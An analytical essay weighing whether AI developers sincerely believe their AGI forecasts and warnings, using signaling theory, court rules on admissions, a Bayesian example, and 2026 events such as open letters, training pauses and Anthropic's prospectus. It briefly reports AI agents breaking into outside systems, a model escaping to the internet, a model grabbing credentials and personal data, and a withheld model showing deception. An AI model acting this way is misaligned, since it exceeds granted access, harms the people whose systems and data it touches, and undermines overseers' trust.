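A speaker can sometimes prove a point by doing something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could persuade employers that a worker is productive, even if it taught nothing. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y, but costs only y/2 for the more productive ones, who find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would earn without studying. A more productive worker who studies is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive workers study, and the employer is right to pay them more.

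If studying were equally hard for more and less able students, they would make the same choice and a diploma would prove nothing about ability, however expensive it was. People often overlook this when they point to the size of AI companies' budgets. An expensive act is evidence of a belief only if it would be a greater sacrifice for someone who didn't hold that belief, and a company that expected to sell nothing more than good chatbots would also want data centers, especially if investors were paying for them. Resignations, pauses and spending count as evidence of sincerity only if they pass this test.

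Turning down profitable business that didn't lead toward AGI would be a good signal that a developer means its stated aim, and holding back a product that customers wanted would be a good signal that it means its warnings. A developer can back a forecast by signing a contract that loses it money if the forecast is wrong, and OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft come close to this. In April 2026, OpenAI agreed to keep sharing revenue even if it reached AGI. That would be expensive for a company that expected the panel to confirm AGI in 2027, but would cost nothing to one that expected it in 2035. The agreement therefore suggests that OpenAI didn't privately expect AGI very soon, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI got a cap on the payments in the same deal and may have doubted that any panel would confirm AGI.

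Unlike the worker in Spence's signaling model, who knows her own ability, a developer doesn't know whether AGI can be built. Even a perfect signal would therefore reveal only what the developer believes.

### Statements against interest

As a rule of thumb, courts believe witnesses with a stake in the case when they say things that hurt themselves. The US Supreme Court explained the rule and its limits in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted carrying it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. When Harris refused to testify, prosecutors had a federal agent repeat his words at Williamson's trial. American courts usually exclude secondhand statements, but they make an exception for damaging admissions, on the theory that even people "who are not especially honest" rarely incriminate themselves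 unless they believe what they are saying.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, held that the exception covers only the damaging remarks and not whatever the speaker says alongside them, because a good way to lie is to mix falsehood with truth. Her rule works well for AI warnings. A developer's statement that its technology could cause a catastrophe deserves some credit, to the extent that it puts off customers or brings in regulators. That credit doesn't extend to the developer's conclusion that a careful company like itself should build the technology first, because that conclusion serves its own interests.

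Four justices, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have excluded everything Harris said. Police had caught him with the drugs, so denial was close to hopeless, and he stood to gain by admitting a small part and presenting Williamson as the "big fish". In their view, even his confession was in his interest. People who regard AI warnings as marketing make the same argument, because they think admitting the danger is part of the sales pitch.

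How much a company's warning proves depends on what the company would have lost by keeping quiet. Anthropic had legal reasons to put its warning in the prospectus, so that warning was less of a sacrifice than it looks. A warning that leads customers to cancel orders is much more convincing. Aims and forecasts seldom go against a developer's interest, but a chief executive who told investors that AGI was further off than they hoped would be worth believing, because saying so would go against the company's interest.

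### The hype explanation

According to the hype explanation, developers talk about AGI and its dangers because the talk brings them money, talent or influence. In the strongest version of this explanation, nobody has to lie. If investors prefer founders who sincerely promise to transform civilization over founders who sincerely promise better software, the founders everyone hears from will be the ones making the grand promises.

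Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such promises could last for decades without results. A company that promises a new insulin has trouble recovering if the insulin fails, but AGI has no agreed definition or fixed date, so its promoters can postpone a missed deadline. Each successful chatbot also makes the larger promise look more plausible. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this deep hype and says it makes the promises "nearly impossible to verify in the present" while they still attract investment, talent and attention. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, more than any private technology startup had raised in one round.

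The best-supported part of the theory is that talk of AGI attracts money. AI Now calls the prospect of AGI central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment" and says that presenting it as always about to arrive sustains spending on the vast computing systems that only a few companies control. It cites the startup founded by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, which was worth $30 billion by March 2025, the year after he left OpenAI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, say that such talk also attracts public money and argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. The $100 billion profit threshold in Microsoft's contract is a good example of such a definition.

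If developers talk about matching human intelligence to raise money, their claims should track their fundraising. Belsunces Gonçalves says that developers' timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but offers only a short list of quotations and doesn't compare dates. Someone could collect the forecasts and check whether the timelines shorten before funding rounds, and whether they shorten more than those of researchers with nothing to sell. If they don't, that would count against the theory. So would private emails in which executives tell one another the same things they tell investors. Some of the promises are also easier to verify than the theory suggests. One of Belsunces Gonçalves's own examples is from 2011, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028.

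The claim that a mission attracts recruits is harder to reconcile with insincerity. A mission attracts researchers only if they believe in it, so a company that recruits this way will soon employ many sincere people, whatever its founders think. Evidence that researchers choose employers for pay and access to computing power, regardless of the mission, would weaken the claim.

Bender and Hanna (2025) focus mainly on sales and attention in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from their book *The AI Con*. They call claims that AI is conscious "a tactic to sell you on AI", but their own example doesn't fit this very well. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google denied it and fired him for leaking confidential information, which is an odd response if the claim helped sell its AI, although a Google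 vice president wrote soon afterwards that science could not settle whether LaMDA had feelings.

Warnings of extinction are the hardest of the developers' claims to explain as marketing, because companies rarely advertise that their products could kill people. AI Now answers that such warnings have a Streisand effect, publicizing what they are supposed to discourage, because they make AI sound all-powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves calls them "wishful worries" that make technology leaders look like the ethical guardians of the future. Both ideas are plausible, but neither source measures the effect. If they are right, people who hear the warnings should become more eager to buy or invest, and the companies that most need customers should give the strongest warnings. If a company kept issuing warnings after it had lost business because of them, that would be evidence against both ideas.

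The theory may explain too much. Belsunces Gonçalves treats near and distant dates, promises of abundance, and predictions of doom all as deep hype. If the theory would have predicted the opposite statements just as well, the statements developers actually made don't support it.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much a statement proves. Suppose that, before hearing from the developers, someone gives them a 20 percent chance of building AGI by a certain date. Insiders believe the developers will succeed with probability 0.9 if they will, and with probability 0.6 if they won't. Insiders who believe it say so with probability 0.95, and those who don't believe it still say it with probability 0.5, because doing so benefits them.

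The chance of hearing the statement in each case is then:

P(statement, if success is coming) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

P(statement, if it is not) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The likelihood ratio is 0.905 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.18. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after hearing the statement is:

(0.2 × 0.905) ÷ (0.2 × 0.905 + 0.8 × 0.77) ≈ 23%

Now suppose that someone proves the insiders are sincere, perhaps by publishing their diaries. What they say no longer matters, only what they believe, so the likelihood ratio becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The chance of success rises to:

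(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

So conclusive proof of sincerity adds only about four percentage points. The statement is better evidence of what the insiders believe, since it raises the chance that they believe in success from 66 to 79 percent. But they would probably have believed in success even if it wasn't coming, so their belief is only weak evidence that it is.

If the hype explanation is completely right, and nonbelievers make the statement exactly as often as believers do, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the chance of success goes back to 20 percent. It doesn't fall below 20 percent, because a motive to say something doesn't show that it is false.

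The most important number is how often insiders would expect success even if they were going to fail. The table varies only that number.

| Chance that insiders believe when success is not coming | Chance of success after the statement | Chance of success after proof of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

If insiders are good judges, proving them sincere is worth a great deal. If they would believe in success regardless, it is worth nothing.

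### What insiders know, and who becomes one

Developers test models before release, know which experiments failed, and would probably notice first if progress slowed. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only because OpenAI told them. This access is a good reason to rank insiders near the top as sources, at least for claims about the next model or two. It is a weaker reason to trust their claims about superintelligence, because they haven't seen a superintelligent system either.

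Private knowledge also raises the question of why the companies don't show more of it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains that if speakers can prove how good they are and can't lie, the best will do so, the next best will follow to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on, until silence looks like weakness. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that by January 2025 Altman was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and on this reasoning listeners might have expected a demonstration. But a company has other reasons for secrecy, since a demonstration might teach its rivals how to build AGI. Sobel's example of proof is also a pianist playing for her listener, which shows her current skill but not how well she will play in five years.

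Someone who thinks AGI is impossible is unlikely to spend a career at a company founded to build it, or to invest in one. Bender and Hanna, who doubt nearly everything the industry says, still accept that some of its funders are "true believers". If founders, staff and investors all believed in AGI before they saw any private evidence, we learn little from the fact that they believe in it now, and they belong near the bottom of the table.

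Selection in hiring doesn't make people who expect AGI wrong, and some of them may have joined early because they understood the evidence early. The most informative insiders are those who changed their minds after joining, because hiring can't explain the change. Examples would be a skeptic who took the job for the salary and came to expect AGI, or a believer who saw the unreleased models and stopped expecting it.

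### When several companies agree

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others all say roughly the same thing, which seems like stronger evidence than one company saying it. If five companies made the statement in the worked example and their judgments were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply. Five ratios of 1.18 would raise the chance of success from 20 percent to about 36 percent, and proof that all five were sincere would raise it to about 65 percent.

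But multiplying is correct only if the companies' beliefs are independent of one another, given whether or not success is coming. AI companies are far from meeting this condition. Bender and Hanna call the market "a small world" in which researchers move easily between a few large companies and the startups those companies fund, and they count 24 Google researchers who left for AI startups in 2022. Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI. The companies also rely on the same scaling laws, so if one company is wrong to trust them, the rest probably are too.

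The philosopher Alvin Goldman, writing about how a novice should choose between experts, considers a guru with slavish followers. If the followers would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong, even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Their agreement is further evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the guru is right.

*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that this kind of reasoning doesn't hold in general. It may not hold here, because followers often choose whom to follow. Alibaba could have spent its money on something else, so its decision to pursue superintelligence reflects some judgment about whether the leading American companies' plans were promising. Five companies' agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one company's word, but probably much weaker than the 36 percent suggests.

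In models that Sobel describes, two informed speakers who report at the same time may both tell the truth if each would lose more from a mismatch than they would gain from a lie. Agreement among AI developers is weaker evidence, because they hear one another's claims before making their own and most of them benefit if people believe AGI is close. That claim would be stronger evidence coming from a company that stood to lose money if investors believed it.

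## What developers' records, conduct and spending show about sincerity

AI developers gained much less from talk of superintelligence before they had companies to finance, so what they said then is a useful check on what they say now. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies" (Alexander, 2026). Partly for this reason, he calls "clearly false" all of the critics' claims that the companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get smaller rivals regulated out of the market.

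### Records from before the companies

Alexander's earliest evidence about sincerity comes from a meeting Amodei attended on 27 October 2013, more than seven years before he helped found Anthropic. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and four other people discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on making superintelligent AI safe. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript the following January, but edited and paraphrased it first, so it may not give his exact words.

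Early in MIRI's transcript, Amodei challenges the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, that developers had to design an AI for safety from the ground up. Amodei raised the example of perception systems that learn from data in ways nobody can inspect, and said he was "skeptical that an AI that employed those kinds of methods would necessarily be dangerous". He asked whether Yudkowsky would put such a system inside a safe AI if Google built one within 10 or 20 years with eyesight close to a human's. Yudkowsky said he mostly would, because a vision system makes no decisions. He worried more about the parts of an AI that choose actions or rewrite the AI itself, where an error could distort its future purpose, and Amodei replied, "Right, clearly."

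So "the exact same warnings" is too strong. Amodei took the danger seriously enough to argue about it in detail, but he doubted that opaque learned systems would bring it about. Anthropic now builds such systems and warns about them. He seems to have become more worried after he joined the industry. That change would normally be good evidence, because hiring can't explain it, but he was also acquiring a stake in AI at the same time. The transcript does rule out the crudest hype explanation, that Amodei took up the subject to sell Claude.

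By 2017 Amodei sounded much more like he does today. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that its safety team consisted of himself and one colleague. In the passage Alexander quotes, he worried that more organizations would start building AGI once they saw how powerful it was, and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" By 2026 he had gone from employee to head of a company about to sell shares, and he was still asking nearly the same question. His consistency while his incentives changed is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he could say now.

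A less flattering story about OpenAI dates from the same year. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that AI labs might avert a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition and eventually working with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

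This is one participant's memory of an argument nine years earlier. If accurate, it suggests that Brockman cared less than Amodei about the danger, but not that he was insincere about AGI. Someone who intended to build it first would also want to know how to raise money and win.

These records show that Amodei was sincere about the danger, but not that he reached his view independently. MIRI described its guests as fellow members of the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and took AI risk seriously early on. Someone who picked up the idea from friends in 2013 could sincerely believe it without having any private evidence for it.

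### From the July statement to the September essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that as AI automates more AI research, progress might become too fast for them to understand or control the results. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance methods to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible in case one became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

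akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signature list that day. It had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei had signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By the next afternoon the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

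Most of these people risked very little by signing. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and employees were signing something the chief scientist had also signed. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, so some may have expected trouble. The signatories also said that no company could risk slowing down alone. A sincere person might well think so, but this position also meant that nobody had to do anything until governments acted.

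The signing rates are also weak evidence of sincerity. thezvi quotes a count from the first evening that put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is too high, because it divides signatories from all of Google by the number of DeepMind employees alone. Anthropic may have the highest rate because it hires people who worry about AI, or because it depends on investors who like to hear that AI is powerful, and the ranking fits both explanations.

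Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. This was a greater sacrifice than signing, since he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure to race, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

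Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, but employees must stay for six to keep any of their shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Someone who privately thought the danger was invented would have had good reason to wait another two months, so his resignation counts as a costly signal of sincerity.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could gain from anything that makes AI look powerful. But in the same announcement he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to raise the value of its shares. Alexander gives a similar example from 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

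Coxon also wrote that his former colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

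Hubinger also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Under Justice O'Connor's rule for damaging admissions, the second statement deserves more credit than the first. Any employee might say that the company is doing its best, but the head of the relevant research has much less reason to announce that it has no such plan, especially when the company is about to sell shares.

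On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had sped up drastically. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

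Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Musk agreed within hours, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

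Agreeing with Amodei's essay was what economists call cheap talk, but Altman's promise was slightly better evidence of sincerity because outsiders could check whether he kept it. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. But neither company had to slow down to keep this promise.

### What the pauses cost

By then OpenAI had paused training at least twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI listed changes it had made after a research model gained limited access to the internet, including a halt to training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

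These pauses show that OpenAI was willing to lose time after something had gone wrong. But a company with no worries about superintelligence would also stop work if its product kept escaping, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses would be better evidence that OpenAI believes its warnings if they had come before anything escaped.

OpenAI also shelved a finished model. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests and would not be released in October as planned. Holding back a product that customers want should count as evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this one back. The tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks, and businesses don't want a model with those faults. OpenAI released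 the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost only weeks of sales.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to an accident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

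It looks much less substantial when measured by its effect on the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published the group's estimates the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). The median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research, which makes up most of the work that leads to better models, continues during the delay.

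Anthropic's less dramatic promise to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones might matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland would like a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while the United States negotiates with China.

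The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how much the delay helps the world, but the delay is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the developer gives something up for it. Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from a better model even if the world gained only two days of safety. Its computing contracts also require minimum payments whether or not it needs the machines, although it can use some of them to serve customers. One reader, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

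The delay is still far from proof that Anthropic believes its own warnings. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time, which made waiting less risky. It also markets itself as the careful company, so the gain in reputation offsets some of what it loses by waiting. A company that believed none of its warnings might have accepted a six-week delay for that reason, but it would be much less likely to accept a year.

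### The money

Some of the companies' biggest sacrifices are financial. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Most of that money is still unspent, because the commitments are to rent or lease computers over the coming years. Anthropic's customers can cut back quickly, but the company would still owe the minimum payments, and missing some of them could put it in default on other agreements.

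Spending across the industry is already enormous. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken in $115.8 billion in a single quarter (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). About 93 percent came from data centers, so buyers paid one supplier roughly $108 billion in three months, not counting buildings and electricity.

Contracts like Anthropic's would ruin a company if demand fell short, so executives who secretly expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign them. The spending is therefore good evidence that the executives expect much more capable AI, or at least much higher sales. It is weaker evidence that they expect superintelligence, since a small share of the $30 trillion potential market Anthropic reportedly boasts of could cover its computing commitments. One percent would be $300 billion a year, enough to cover them in two and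 a half years if the company had no other costs.

But the $30 trillion market depends on something close to AGI. No existing software market is anywhere near that size, and AI could create one only by doing a large share of the work people are now paid to do, which is roughly how OpenAI defines AGI. An investor who finances the computers because of that market's size has already assumed that the developers will mostly succeed.

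Forecasts can rely on similar reasoning. RAND, an American research organization, reviewed methods of predicting AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It lists investment among the inputs it considers informative, because investment "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". The review also discusses reflexivity, the way forecasts shape what they predict, and recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. The review itself may not fully meet that standard, since models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft.

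The objection is that forecasts and spending can reinforce each other without anyone learning anything new about whether AGI can be built. A developer predicts AGI, investors fund the developer because of the prediction, and the developer spends the money on data centers. Analysts then treat the data centers as evidence that AGI is coming, which makes the next prediction easier to believe and the next funding round easier to raise.

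In the worked example from signalling theory, proof that insiders sincerely expected success had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raised the chance of success from 20 percent to 27 percent. If heavy spending had the same ratio and were independent of that belief, the combined ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the chance would rise to 36 percent. If the companies spend only because they believe they will succeed, the spending adds no further evidence once the belief is known, and the chance stays at 27 percent.

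Spending on AI rests partly on evidence other than developers' forecasts. Lenders and landlords can also inspect sales figures, and sales to paying customers are some evidence of what the models can do now. Spending can also help cause success, even when it isn't good evidence that success is coming, because it buys the chips and researchers that progress depends on. But if investors supplied money because they believed a forecast, their investment can't confirm it.

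### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 is the most formal statement of danger that any of these companies has made. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic writes in the prospectus's central sentence that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others. The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures".

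The sentence is much more cautious than the headlines about it. Anthropic attributes the concern to unnamed people, some of whom work there, and presents the danger as dependent on a lack of safeguards. An investor reading it would not learn that the chief executive has put the chance of catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent.

The length of the warnings is weak evidence that they are sincere. The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to Mills. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and its computers are not generally seen as a threat to civilization.

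Wording in a prospectus is better evidence than the same wording in an essay, because investors can more easily sue over it if it's wrong. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an untrue statement of an important fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show they took reasonable care. If Amodei exaggerated on a personal blog, an investor who sued over it would usually have to prove intent.

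Anthropic has a strong legal reason to be accurate about things that have already happened. Courts have faulted companies for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had come true, so a company that did this would risk a lawsuit. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had entered outside systems during tests. In one case, a model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

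The prospectus also contains evidence about the stated aim. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. AI systems were therefore already helping to build their successors, and Anthropic could be liable if what it told investors were untrue.

The law is a weaker test of sincerity for predictions of catastrophe, because shareholders often sue over risks a company failed to mention but rarely over too many warnings. Leaving out extinction would have been especially awkward after Hubinger's post. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that if Anthropic played the risk down, its head of alignment science would be on public record contradicting it. Anthropic's lawyers might therefore have included the warning even if they thought it was nonsense.

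Liability arguably adds more credibility to the company's optimism. Anthropic wrote that it believes AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", and it expects a greater change than industrialization or electricity brought. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can be false if the speaker doesn't hold it. If emails showed that Anthropic's leaders didn't believe in the transformation, investors could use them in court. The protection is limited because judges tend to dismiss vague enthusiasm as ordinary salesmanship, but there are few other places where a developer can be sued for not meaning what it says.

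Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. This warning is harder to dismiss as legal caution because it describes a specific way shareholders could lose everything. It is also one of the few in the filing that concern a danger to both investors and the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, which is true of most prospectuses, since they exist to protect people who buy shares.

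Anthropic's pitch to investors also includes the danger of AI. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a letter to prospective shareholders in which the founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good" and that they had started the company largely to help the world avoid the dangers. Investors who believe this have another reason to buy shares, so Justice Ginsburg's objection to Harris's confession applies here too.

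### Sincere, but how worried?

Alexander's case is strongest against the claim that developers are deliberately lying about AI risk. Anyone who makes that claim would have to explain why Amodei discussed the subject when he was a biophysicist, why Coxon gave up his shares, and why academics with no company express similar fears in surveys. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a founder can evidently raise a great deal of money without predicting doom.

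But the hype explanation doesn't require founders to lie if investors favor those who sincerely believe their own grand promises. A founder who had been thinking about superintelligence since 2013 is the sort of person such investors would choose. The early records therefore refute the plot Alexander describes, but leave open why people with these beliefs ended up running the industry. Most of the evidence also concerns Amodei and his colleagues, and doesn't necessarily apply to Altman or Musk.

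The best answer to Alexander's post is Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which appeared a month before it. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, although he wouldn't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and its rivals would have to catch up. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks inside the company would stay independent. They would either earn salaries similar to those of its employees, paid by people with an interest in the result, or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that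 audited Enron before it collapsed. He argues that bank supervisors are different because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

Amodei's own essay gives Karpf some support. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but supporting it is weak evidence of sincerity, since a company that cared only about commercial advantage could support it too.

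The public offering is a weaker test of sincerity than Karpf suggests, though. Amodei's theory is that a careful company can influence the others to adopt better practices, and that it has more influence when it is in the lead. Staying in the lead takes hundreds of billions of dollars, and selling shares is an obvious way to raise them. Amodei would probably take Anthropic public whether he was sincere or cynical, so the offering is very weak evidence of either.

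The corresponding weakness of Amodei's theory is that it can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The sacrifices described here are real, but small relative to the company's size and the danger he describes. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent might be expected to accept far larger losses to reduce it, unless he thinks a less careful company would take his place.

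Amodei's reasoning depends mostly on that exception, and neither his old conversations nor his current contracts can show whether it is true. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would be the most expensive signal of all, but he attaches no test result or date to the promise, so outsiders cannot tell when it should take effect.

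## How earlier declared aims turned out

Developers can sincerely expect to build AGI and still be wrong. Researchers have declared much the same aim since the 1950s, often predicting when they would achieve it, and most of the early dates have passed.

### The founders' predictions

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues). In it, four scientists proposed a two-month study by ten men the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

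The four expected "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems, though people often retell this as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. Even the more modest aim was too hopeful. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), John McCarthy, who had the idea for the project, recalled that most guests came only for short periods and that there was "no real joint work". He thought the summer mattered mainly because it gave the subject a name.

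The four also misjudged the main difficulty, writing that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but their inability to write good enough programs. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another of the four, doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early forecasts against their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that a Samsung phone is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

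On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a speech written with his colleague Allen Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

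The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to tell neighboring countries apart on any map. But they had planned the proof themselves, and Simon had predicted that a computer would discover one. Whether the music prediction came true is a matter of taste, and the psychology prediction is too loosely worded to score.

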